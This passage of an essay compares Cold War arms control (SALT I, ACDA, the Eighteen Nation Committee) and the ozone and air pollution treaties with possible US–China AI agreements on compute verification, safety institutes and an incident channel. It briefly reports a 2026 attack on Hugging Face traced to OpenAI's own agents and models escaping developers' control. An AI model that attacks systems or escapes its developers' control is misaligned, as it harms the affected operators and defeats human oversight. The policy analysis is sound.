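| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet total as share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 834 | 200 | 24% |
| 1965 | 854 | 270 | 32% |
| 1966 | 904 | 300 | 33% |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 460 | 44% |
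| 1968 | 1,054 | 800 | 76% |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,050 | 100% |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,300 | 123% |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,510 | 143% |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,527 | 145% |

In 1964 a freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer than a quarter as many of these launchers as the United States. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that this gave Moscow a second reason to refuse. By the time SALT opened, the Soviet Union could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Soviet leaders wanted to turn their growing military power into diplomatic influence and prestige.

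The same trend gave the United States a reason to hurry. Nixon wrote to Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and must not be allowed to open one in their favour. The trend was also predictable, since anyone in mid-1968 who expected the previous year's increase of 340 launchers to continue would have forecast equality by the spring of 1969.

Despite equality in one type of launcher, the United States still had far more missiles on submarines, more long-range bombers and better technology in 1969. By 1972 the Soviet Union was well ahead in land-based launchers, and the Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that covered offensive missiles, let it keep that lead. Cameron gives the Soviet limit as 1,618, more than the country had in service because the limit included silos still under construction. By dismantling older launchers, the United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines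 and the Soviet Union up to 950. The agreement did not limit bombers. Each government could tell its critics that it was ahead in something, which may be as close to equality as such different arsenals could come.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why arms control is rare. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a limit that leaves both better off. Fear of cheating can prevent a deal, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors see enough. Coe and Vaynman argue that states hold back because of what else the inspectors would learn.

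An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, monitoring must be good enough that neither side would gain by cheating. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would gain by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it had learned. If the rivals' own intelligence is good enough, they can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors. If not, they need an open deal, with inspections or other cooperation that meets both requirements.

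A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a limit is worth 10 to each of two states and an arms race is worth 4 to each. A state that cheats without being caught gets 16. If its rival catches it, the arms race resumes and it gets 4. Where *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth on average:

4*p* + 16(1 − *p*) = 16 − 12*p*

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this falls to 10, at *p* = 0.5. The monitoring state might also be tempted to break the agreement and use secrets worth *s*. It would then get 4 + *s*, so it will keep the agreement only if *s* is no more than 6.

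| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of cheating | Value of secrets learned | Value of exploiting them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak intelligence | 30% | 12.4 | 0 | 4 | No deal, because cheating pays |
| Good satellites | 70% | 7.6 | 0 | 4 | Deal |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 8.8 | 3 | 7 | Deal |
| Unrestricted inspections | 90% | 5.2 | 8 | 12 | No deal, because exploiting secrets pays |

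Replacing weak intelligence with good satellites makes a deal possible. Unrestricted inspections raise the chance of catching a cheat to 90 percent, from 60 percent with limited inspections, but they make a deal impossible. The satellites score zero for secrets revealed by signing because they take the same photographs with or without a treaty.

How good monitoring must be also depends on how much a side could gain by cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 22 instead of 16, the chance of catching it would have to reach two-thirds, and the limited inspections would no longer be enough. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a complete ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the limit is zero. In their model, unlike in this example, the two sides interact over many periods and bargain over how to divide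 the gains, so one can offer the other better terms in return for compliance.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with cases from before and during the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to observe. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly serve military purposes. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets.

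The trade-off eased during the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections, and the sensor used to detect banned missiles at a Soviet factory did not reveal the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence.

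Some officials described the trade-off in their own documents before anyone knew the talks would fail, so hindsight probably explains little of how severe it looks. Even without this problem, governments might not have agreed. In 1964, for example, the Soviet Union's inferiority might have been enough to prevent a freeze even with perfect satellites. In her later 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can also make arms control possible.

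### Arms control for advantage

Coe and Vaynman explain when rivals can limit weapons safely but say less about why rivals choose particular limits. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, warns that states often use negotiations to compete. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different idea of what causes war. People who blame arms industries and militarism seek disarmament, those who blame weapons that reward a first strike seek stability, and those who blame aggressive states seek advantage by restricting a dangerous rival more than themselves. Maurer argues that the ABM Treaty appealed to all three groups, not only to those seeking advantage.

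The United States nonetheless sought an advantage in SALT I. The Soviet Union was adding launchers quickly, while Congress was reluctant to fund new American weapons. In August 1969 Nixon's missile defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Cameron, drawing on Maurer, writes that the agreements capped the Soviet build-up and moved the competition towards technology, where the United States was stronger. The administration expected to have around 3,200 independently targeted warheads on its missiles when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977.

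On this view, Washington valued equal numbers partly because they would not last. A contemporary who took the opening of SALT as proof that both sides wanted to end the arms race would have misread the motive. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, so competitive motives alone cannot explain why agreements are rare.

SALT I did not limit warheads, which fits both arguments. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the United States did not want to give up its lead in warheads. SALT I therefore does not show which mattered more. Most likely, satellites made a limit on launchers possible, and each side's hopes of advantage made it acceptable at home.

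### What outsiders can see of AI

Outsiders can see some of the physical equipment behind advanced AI. A large data centre needs a big building, heavy cooling and a large power supply, and satellites can photograph it during construction. Its power use gives a rough idea of how much computing it could do. Governments can also track AI chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

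It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. Unlike a missile silo, which has only one plausible use, the same data centre can train a new model, answer questions from users of an old one or do scientific work unrelated to frontier AI. Algorithms and trained models are files, which satellites cannot photograph. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma that states may want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than equally powerful cyber weapons, and AI is more like the cyber weapons.

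Counting data centres could also miss violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers are learning to spread training across several sites. A state might secretly combine groups of perhaps 5,000 chips to get around a ban on large training runs, and better algorithms would reduce the computing it needed. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of trying to find secret data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. So satellites could help negotiators with AI, but much less than they did with missiles.

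### Which verification methods are ready

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared computing was what the state claimed, and that it was not hiding any more. Their report covers computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and describes six largely independent ways of checking it. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

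| Method | What it could help establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Number and location of declared chips | Available now | Inspectors need access to data centres |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites or false declarations | Available now | Staff may stay loyal or lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or false declarations | Available now | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |
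| Limits on data links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot join in a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology | Requires physical access and monitoring |
| Devices and sensors attached to chips | Whether actual computing matches the declaration | Needs research and testing | States may tamper with or deceive them |
| Security features inside chips | What chips are doing, or where they are | Needs research and testing | Existing chips may need replacing |

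Scher and Thiergart describe an approach called compute accounting. A data centre would keep a record of its work, and inspectors would rerun part of it on computers that both sides trusted. The aim would be to show that too little computing was left over for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 6.5 million, only 700,000 would remain, too few for a prohibited training run that needed a million. No one has yet built the trusted computers that a rival government would need before accepting the result.

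Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of research. One promising exception is a secure processor that would attach to existing chips and compare their activity with a declared task. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years. Both reports predate the incidents of 2026, so their estimates may be too cautious if governments or companies have since put more money into the work.

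For now, the choice resembles that of 1964. Today's methods either need access to sensitive sites or depend on people whose reliability is uncertain, and the methods that could protect commercial and military secrets are mostly unfinished. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese inspector in an American one, might learn how a model works or how to steal it. Baker and colleagues focus on methods that keep models, data and code confidential because this could ease the trade-off, as the factory sensor did in 1987.

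Equality would also be harder to judge for AI than for missiles. The superpowers could count launchers, but two countries with equal numbers of chips may have models of very different ability. If China believes it is behind, it has the same reason to refuse a freeze as the Soviet Union had in 1964. American controls on chip exports make this problem worse. Scher and Thiergart note that such controls make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, but they also give those countries a lead that others may not want to make permanent.

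The closest AI equivalent to the arrival of satellites would be a successful test of a monitoring device in a working data centre with thousands of AI chips. Experts chosen by both governments would try to hide a large training run, and the device would have to detect it without revealing the model, its data or its code. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for tests by people trying to defeat the equipment. Trial inspections later served a similar purpose in the chemical weapons talks.

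Unlike a satellite, such a device would need the permission of the country it monitored. A closer equivalent to a satellite would let a government tell from outside, perhaps from power use, whether a rival's chips were training a model. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult against a state determined to hide its work. Even a clear technical success might not bring a treaty soon. Nearly 12 years passed between the first satellite photographs and SALT I.

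## Government offices able to negotiate

Satellites let the United States count Soviet missile silos, but officials in Washington still had to choose a limit, write it into a treaty and win over the departments that disliked it. A government with an office for this work can move quickly when a rival becomes willing to deal.

An office responsible for negotiating treaties can prepare drafts that other departments have already reviewed. It employs scientists and lawyers who know the subject, and it can pay for research on verification, which a defence ministry has little reason to fund. It also makes one senior official responsible for seeking an agreement, whereas generals and weapons designers have other duties, which a treaty usually makes harder.

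### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

In 1960 the Eisenhower administration gathered the State Department's supporters of a test ban into a small Disarmament Administration, partly to answer Kennedy's charge that it had neglected arms control. Once elected, Kennedy asked Congress for a separate agency. He signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) on 26 September 1961, less than a month after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing.

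Koplow's *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* lists four tasks for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency: conducting and coordinating research, preparing and managing American participation in negotiations, informing the public, and preparing to run any system for monitoring compliance. The agency's director was the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state.

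Many members of Congress distrusted the idea of an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The law barred the agency from interfering with private gun ownership and ruled out any cut in American forces without a treaty or further legislation. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, warned that the agency could become known as "a sort of bureau of beatniks", as Krepon recalls in *ACDA*. Kennedy chose a Republican, William Foster, as its first director, which helped to reassure sceptics.

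The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was small. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) says it never had more than 250 staff, while Koplow gives a usual range of 200 to 300. The 1961 law authorised up to $10 million to start it, or roughly $110 million in 2026 prices. ACDA spent some of its money on verification. In 1967 it and the Defense Department tested whether inspectors could confirm that a country was dismantling nuclear weapons. Inspectors with more access were better at spotting fake weapons, but they also saw more classified details of the real ones.

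### A test ban text written a year early

ACDA's clearest contribution to a treaty was a draft that almost nobody expected to need. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who worked on the test ban for the agency in those years, describes how the draft came about.

In the summer of 1962 ACDA drafted two treaties. One banned all nuclear tests and included inspections, and the other banned all except underground tests. The heads of the departments concerned spent most of their time on the inspection rules in the first. They approved the second with little discussion, since hardly anyone thought Moscow would accept it. ACDA also gave early drafts to the British embassy, and the British advised that only a very simple text would have a chance. On 27 August the United States and Britain presented both drafts in Geneva, and the Soviet Union immediately rejected them.

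By early 1963 other projects were competing with the test ban. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, preferred a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons to other countries. His chief adviser on Soviet affairs, Llewellyn Thompson, thought Khrushchev was too preoccupied with his quarrel with China to negotiate seriously about testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, opposed any treaty that did not allow some testing.

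In March the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, urged Kennedy to make a new approach to Khrushchev and suggested sending special emissaries. Foster's agency drafted a letter for Kennedy and Macmillan to send. The draft played down Macmillan's hope for a summit and kept the test ban separate from Rusk's declaration. Kennedy used some of its wording, but the final letter of 15 April gave the declaration equal standing with the test ban. Khrushchev agreed on 8 May to receive the emissaries. Foster had also twice recommended a halt to atmospheric testing, which Kennedy pledged in his American University speech that June.

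The emissaries negotiated in Moscow from 15 to 25 July, starting from the limited draft of the previous August. Goodby thinks that without ACDA the key decisions would probably have waited for Kennedy's expected second term. But he is judging his own office, and he makes the same claim for Macmillan's pressure. He also lists Kennedy's personal interest, the Cuban crisis and the advice of Soviet scientists as causes. It is easier to show that ACDA saved time at the end, because negotiators who had to write a treaty from scratch and then clear it with hostile departments would be unlikely to have finished in ten days.

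### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT

ACDA's next major project was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency again had opponents in its own government. Parts of the State Department wanted a NATO fleet armed with nuclear weapons, which Moscow saw as a way of giving West Germany access to them. ACDA pressed for the treaty, the fleet plan lapsed, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

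The agency had less control over SALT. Gerard Smith, who had argued for a hotline years earlier, became its director in 1969 and led the American delegation, but Kissinger ran the policy from the White House through the Verification Panel. He chaired this committee of senior officials from the State and Defense Departments, the armed forces, the CIA and ACDA. For each type of weapon, its staff asked how the Soviet Union might cheat on a limit, how soon American intelligence would notice and what the United States could do in response. They then combined the limits into alternative packages for Nixon. The panel therefore did much of the preparatory work that Congress had assigned to ACDA.

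Kissinger also negotiated privately with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Krepon, who later worked at ACDA, writes that Kissinger sent the government's experts on "analytical tangents" while he managed the real diplomacy himself. Neither Smith nor Secretary of State William Rogers knew what he was discussing with Dobrynin. These private talks produced the compromise of May 1971, which left unclear whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines. The two sides had to settle that the following year.

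Congress had created ACDA to negotiate arms control agreements. The agency annoyed Nixon and Kissinger by warning against leaving missiles with multiple warheads unrestricted. The United States had just signed its most important arms control agreements when Nixon was re-elected in 1972. After the election, the agency lost 20 percent of its employees and a third of its budget, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches*.

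### Soviet soldiers and diplomats

The Soviet Union had no equivalent of ACDA. Its foreign ministry supplied the head of the SALT delegation, but the armed forces kept information about Soviet weapons from civilians. Early in the talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the Soviet side, took an American delegate aside and asked that the Americans not discuss details of Soviet forces in front of his civilian colleagues. For much of the negotiation, the two delegations used American figures for both sides.

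This arrangement did not prevent an agreement. In Moscow, a commission of senior party, military, foreign ministry and intelligence officials settled the Soviet position, so people who knew the numbers took part in the decisions. A government can evidently negotiate without a specialised agency if its diplomats and military experts have some other way to work out a position together. But Soviet diplomats who did not know what forces their own side had could hardly suggest a compromise on numbers, and had to wait for instructions from Moscow.

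### The Eighteen Nation Committee

Governments also need somewhere to present their drafts. In December 1961 the United Nations endorsed the superpowers' plan for an Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament. The committee had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight from neither, though France never took its seat. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee, which began meeting in Geneva in March 1962.

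This was a standing forum, a negotiating body that exists before any particular treaty. A government with a new idea could put it on record there without first arranging a conference. The United States presented its test ban drafts of August 1962 and its hotline proposal of that December to the committee. The eight other members could also suggest compromises. For example, they proposed allowing more test ban inspections spread over a longer period, which ACDA took up in its draft letter to Khrushchev.

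American and Soviet delegates settled the hotline agreement outside the committee's sessions, and the emissaries completed the test ban in Moscow. The committee played a larger part in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members negotiated between 1965 and 1968.

The committee had met 431 times by August 1969, so an observer could learn almost nothing from seeing it in session. A new draft from one of the superpowers was more informative, though it could also mislead, as the Soviet rejections of August 1962 showed.

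### Whether an office creates agreements or reveals intent

Leaders who want agreements are more likely to set up offices to negotiate them. Kennedy had called for an arms control agency before he became president, and by April 1961 he had decided to continue Eisenhower's pursuit of a test ban. On this view, ACDA's founding reflected what Kennedy already intended, and he might have got the same treaty with a few good lawyers in the State Department.

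The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) did best when the president shared its aims, and Koplow observes that its influence grew when its director was close to the country's leaders. Nixon bypassed it. Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, its officials usually sided with the Pentagon against agreements. Because the agency existed throughout, the director's views, his access to the president and the agency's budget were better guides to American policy than its existence alone.

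The United States was also able to negotiate arms treaties without ACDA. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, let it go to a vote of the full Senate on condition that the agency merge into the State Department. The merger took effect in 1999, and the United States signed arms treaties with Russia in 2002 and 2010.

The limited test ban is hard to explain by Kennedy's intentions alone, because he preferred a complete ban. The limited text was ready because ACDA and the British had drafted it even though it seemed unlikely to be used, and ACDA had already taken it through review by the other departments. An office like ACDA probably affects how quickly a government can respond to a chance to negotiate, and which options it has ready, more than whether the chance arises.

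The founding of ACDA was still valuable as evidence of intent. It came soon after the Berlin Wall went up and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, when most other signs pointed away from agreement. Congress also passed the law creating the agency by large majorities, which suggested that a modest treaty might find support in the Senate. When a leader only appoints an adviser, there is no similar evidence of intent or legislative support.

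### AI institutes and the Super Intelligence Force

The closest AI counterparts to ACDA are the government institutes that test advanced models. The American one is part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Adjusted for inflation, the $10 million Congress authorised for ACDA in 1961 was worth about eleven times as much.

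CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was acting director in November. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

Some of CAISSI's work could still be useful to negotiators. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale AI published a test, developed with the centre, of the risks that models pose in chemistry. Two governments that wanted to limit dangerous capabilities would need tests that both trusted. But CAISSI has no public instruction to develop tests for that purpose. In 2025 the Commerce Department defined the centre's international role to include guarding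 American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

Congress has not given the centre a legal mandate comparable to ACDA's. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

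Meanwhile, control is moving to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials will work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear political interference in the centre's findings, while others think the centre may gain prominence and money. ACDA's experience supports both views. Its closeness to the president increased its influence but also made it vulnerable when a president disliked its advice.

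In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None comes from the State Department. Trump said the group would keep the United States in the lead and coordinate its dealings with companies, religious organisations and others (KIOS, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). He did not mention negotiating with foreign governments. In September Clayton had rejected calls for a pause because other countries were continuing to develop AI.

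| Office | Legal basis | Staff | Budget | Remit to negotiate | Remit to research treaty verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA, 1961 | Act of Congress | About 250 at most | Up to $10 million authorised at the start | Yes | Yes |
| CAISSI (United States) | Commerce Department unit without its own law | Small, no figure reported | $10 million a year | None announced | None announced |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Part of a government department, without its own law | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About $80 million a year | None announced | None announced |
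| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of research institutions | Drawn from its members | Not public | None announced | None announced |
| Super Intelligence Force (United States) | Presidential task force with a charter | Four named leaders | Not public | None announced | None announced |

China's association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities, laboratories and government-linked research bodies. It represents China at meetings with foreign institutes, but it is not a single government office. An international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises. China is not a member, so the network cannot play the role for AI that the Eighteen Nation Committee played for disarmament.

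Treasury Secretary Bessent, who also handles trade with Beijing, has said more about the talks with China than any other American official. A small circle around a president can reach a deal, as Kissinger did, but he could draw on the Verification Panel's studies of what each limit would mean and how the Soviet Union might evade it. Nobody has reported similar studies of limits on AI. The lack of an office to do them fits Trump's statement in September that he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi.

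### Staff for the incident channel

The channel that the two governments announced in September requires much less than a treaty would, but it still needs staff. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments must first require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and each would probably need dedicated technical staff. He suggested that existing safety institutes could house these teams.

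The United States has no federal law that broadly regulates AI. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July. If the 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended, and would have had to tell only California. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it wrote that rule for network failures and intrusions in general, not for models that escape their developers' control.

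Clayton's group may recommend changes. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter includes reviewing how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and how to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. The group has 120 days to report, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. Existing powers may be too weak to make every major developer report incidents quickly.

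House Republicans have proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to study the causes of major incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate, and its members would have to vote before opening each investigation. It could help officials learn from an attack, but it would act too late to warn Beijing about one.

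The staff would also have to make difficult decisions at short notice about when to alert the other government. Triolo expects that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Officials would need technical evidence of an intrusion to apply Triolo's threshold, perhaps before anyone knew its effects. They could wait for visible damage if they used Chan's, but the other government might already suspect an attack by the time the warning arrived.

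Staffing a desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week per seat, or just over four full-time people. Two technical specialists on every shift would therefore require at least nine people, before allowing for holidays or illness. Either government could afford that, but it would noticeably strain a centre with CAISSI's budget.

American officials would also face a version of the Soviet diplomats' problem, because companies hold most of the facts about their own models. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent's speech of 10 November left unclear whether the channel was working. A named office on each side, with technical staff and a legal right to demand information from developers, would be better evidence of progress than another announcement by the two leaders.

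## Framework conventions on ozone, air pollution and climate

Even when a government has a negotiating office and a draft treaty, other governments may refuse limits. They may instead agree to a framework convention, which leaves binding limits to later protocols. Governments did this for ozone, air pollution and climate. Limits followed in all three cases, but they solved much more of the problem in some than in others.

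### How the method works

A framework convention starts with an aim broad enough that few governments have to change their policies to sign. It sets up a secretariat (a small permanent staff that collects documents and arranges meetings) and a conference of the parties (the regular meeting of all member governments). Each party reports on matters such as its emissions, research and laws, so the parties have a common set of figures to discuss. When enough governments want limits, they negotiate a protocol, which binds only those that ratify it.

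Koivurova and Pölönen contrast this design with some older environmental treaties, which had no institutions for developing their rules. When governments learned something new about a pollutant covered by one of those treaties, they had to organise a new negotiation.

A framework convention is a binding treaty from the start. The Graduate Institute in Geneva (2021) calls the opposite belief a misconception in its teaching material on health treaties, but adds that protocols take time to negotiate and bring into force. The early duties are often so general that they are hard to break, so the method depends on what happens after signature.

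### The ozone problem, 1974 to 1981

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and do not burn. Molina and Rowland pointed out that their stability is also a danger. CFCs last for decades, long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

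- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. The two chemists were reasoning from laboratory chemistry and production figures, and nobody had yet measured an ozone loss that could be attributed to CFCs.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called a meeting in Washington in March 1977, where experts from about 30 countries adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. The plan divided research among international organisations and created a committee to assess the results, but it set no limits on production.

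The United States went further by itself, banning CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. This unilateral restraint was fairly easy, since other propellants were available and many American consumers had already stopped buying the sprays. The European Community, whose firms were large exporters, waited until 1980 and then agreed only to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent and not to add production capacity. It already had much more capacity than it needed.

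### The Vienna Convention

Formal work on a convention began in Stockholm in January 1982, when a UNEP group of legal and technical experts met for the first time. In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed adding limits on CFCs. The United States came to support a worldwide aerosol ban, along with Canada, Switzerland and the Nordic states. Together they were known as the Toronto Group. The European Community responded by proposing a worldwide cap on production capacity.

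Each side wanted the rest of the world to adopt the rule it already followed, and each saw what was wrong with the other's proposal. An aerosol ban would have left refrigeration, foam and solvents free to grow, while a capacity cap would have let European factories raise output for years before they reached the cap. Neither side gave way, and in March 1985 the governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which set no limits.

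The convention requires parties to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm people or the environment by changing the ozone layer. It also requires them to cooperate on research and exchange information, and it allows their conference to adopt protocols. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances to study. But at the same meeting, governments passed a separate resolution asking UNEP to hold a workshop and resume negotiations on CFCs, aiming to sign a protocol in 1987 if possible.

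### From the ozone hole to Montreal

Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in the Antarctic spring. No model had predicted a loss of this size. American satellites had recorded the same low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors. NASA scientists rechecked the data and found that the thin area covered the whole continent.

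At the first of UNEP's 1986 workshops, held in Rome in May, participants argued over production statistics and made little progress. At the second, in Leesburg, Virginia, in September, they discussed the effects of different controls with less attention to official positions, and several left thinking a compromise was possible. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva that December.

American industry changed its position between the Leesburg workshop and the Geneva talks. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed further regulation and had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users announced that it would support a limit on the growth of world CFC production, and DuPont soon called for international limits too. The company said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation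 created demand for them.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and 24 states and the European Community signed it that day. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then required cuts of 20 percent by the mid-1990s and 50 percent by the end of the century. A later freeze applied to halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. Parties had to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join.

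The protocol let parties tighten these cuts without negotiating another treaty. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption could change the schedule for everyone, including those who had voted against the change. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment and ratification. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

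### What Vienna added

It is difficult to give Vienna's institutions much credit for the Montreal Protocol. When governments signed the protocol, none had filed a report under the convention, which took effect only a year later, in September 1988. Its conference of the parties first met in 1989. The useful part of the Vienna meeting in those years was the resolution, which gave UNEP a subject, a mandate and a target date. UNEP could have received the same instructions without a convention, although a conference that had agreed on nothing else might not have issued them.

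The ozone hole probably made governments and voters take ozone loss more seriously. Its effect on the terms of the Montreal Protocol is less clear, because scientists did not yet know what caused it. The aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine became public only after the signing. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. They relied more on a large international assessment from 1986, which projected serious ozone losses if CFC production kept growing. But Benedick's account covers only the negotiating room, and the hole may still have influenced the people who gave delegations their instructions, since they had seen the satellite pictures.

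Domestic law and substitutes for CFCs help explain why industry changed its position. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers therefore faced possible national limits that would not bind their European competitors. They were better off with a treaty that bound everyone, and the firms with the strongest research departments could expect to sell the substitutes. Some Europeans suspected that DuPont already had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty for commercial reasons.

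Members of Congress also introduced bills in 1987 that would have restricted imports of CFCs, and of some products made with them, from countries without comparable controls. This threat gave exporters in Europe and Japan a reason to prefer a treaty. The protocol's own trade restrictions probably did more to bring in countries that had not taken part in the early bargaining, since a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers as others joined.

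Governments probably accepted limits because of the science and American domestic pressure, and were probably able to do so within 30 months because of the Vienna resolution. In March 1985, the convention alone gave little reason to expect 50% cuts, and the resolution was a better indication that they might follow.

### Air pollution and climate

The ozone negotiators had an earlier model in the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Scientists in Sweden and Norway had shown that sulphur from other countries was making lakes there acidic, but Britain and West Germany, two of the main sources, resisted cuts. The Soviet Union wanted a subject on which East and West could cooperate, so the convention was partly a by-product of better relations. It committed parties to reduce air pollution "as far as possible" and supported a network of monitoring stations used to estimate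 how much of each country's sulphur landed in the others.

Reports of dying forests led West Germany to switch from opposing emission cuts to supporting them in 1982. In March 1984 ten governments met in Ottawa and promised to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent, and in July 1985 a protocol signed in Helsinki made this cut binding, with a deadline of 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. Several countries that signed were already close to the target, so the protocol partly recorded cuts they would have made anyway. Later protocols covered other pollutants and set different limits for different countries, based on how much pollution the affected land and water could absorb.

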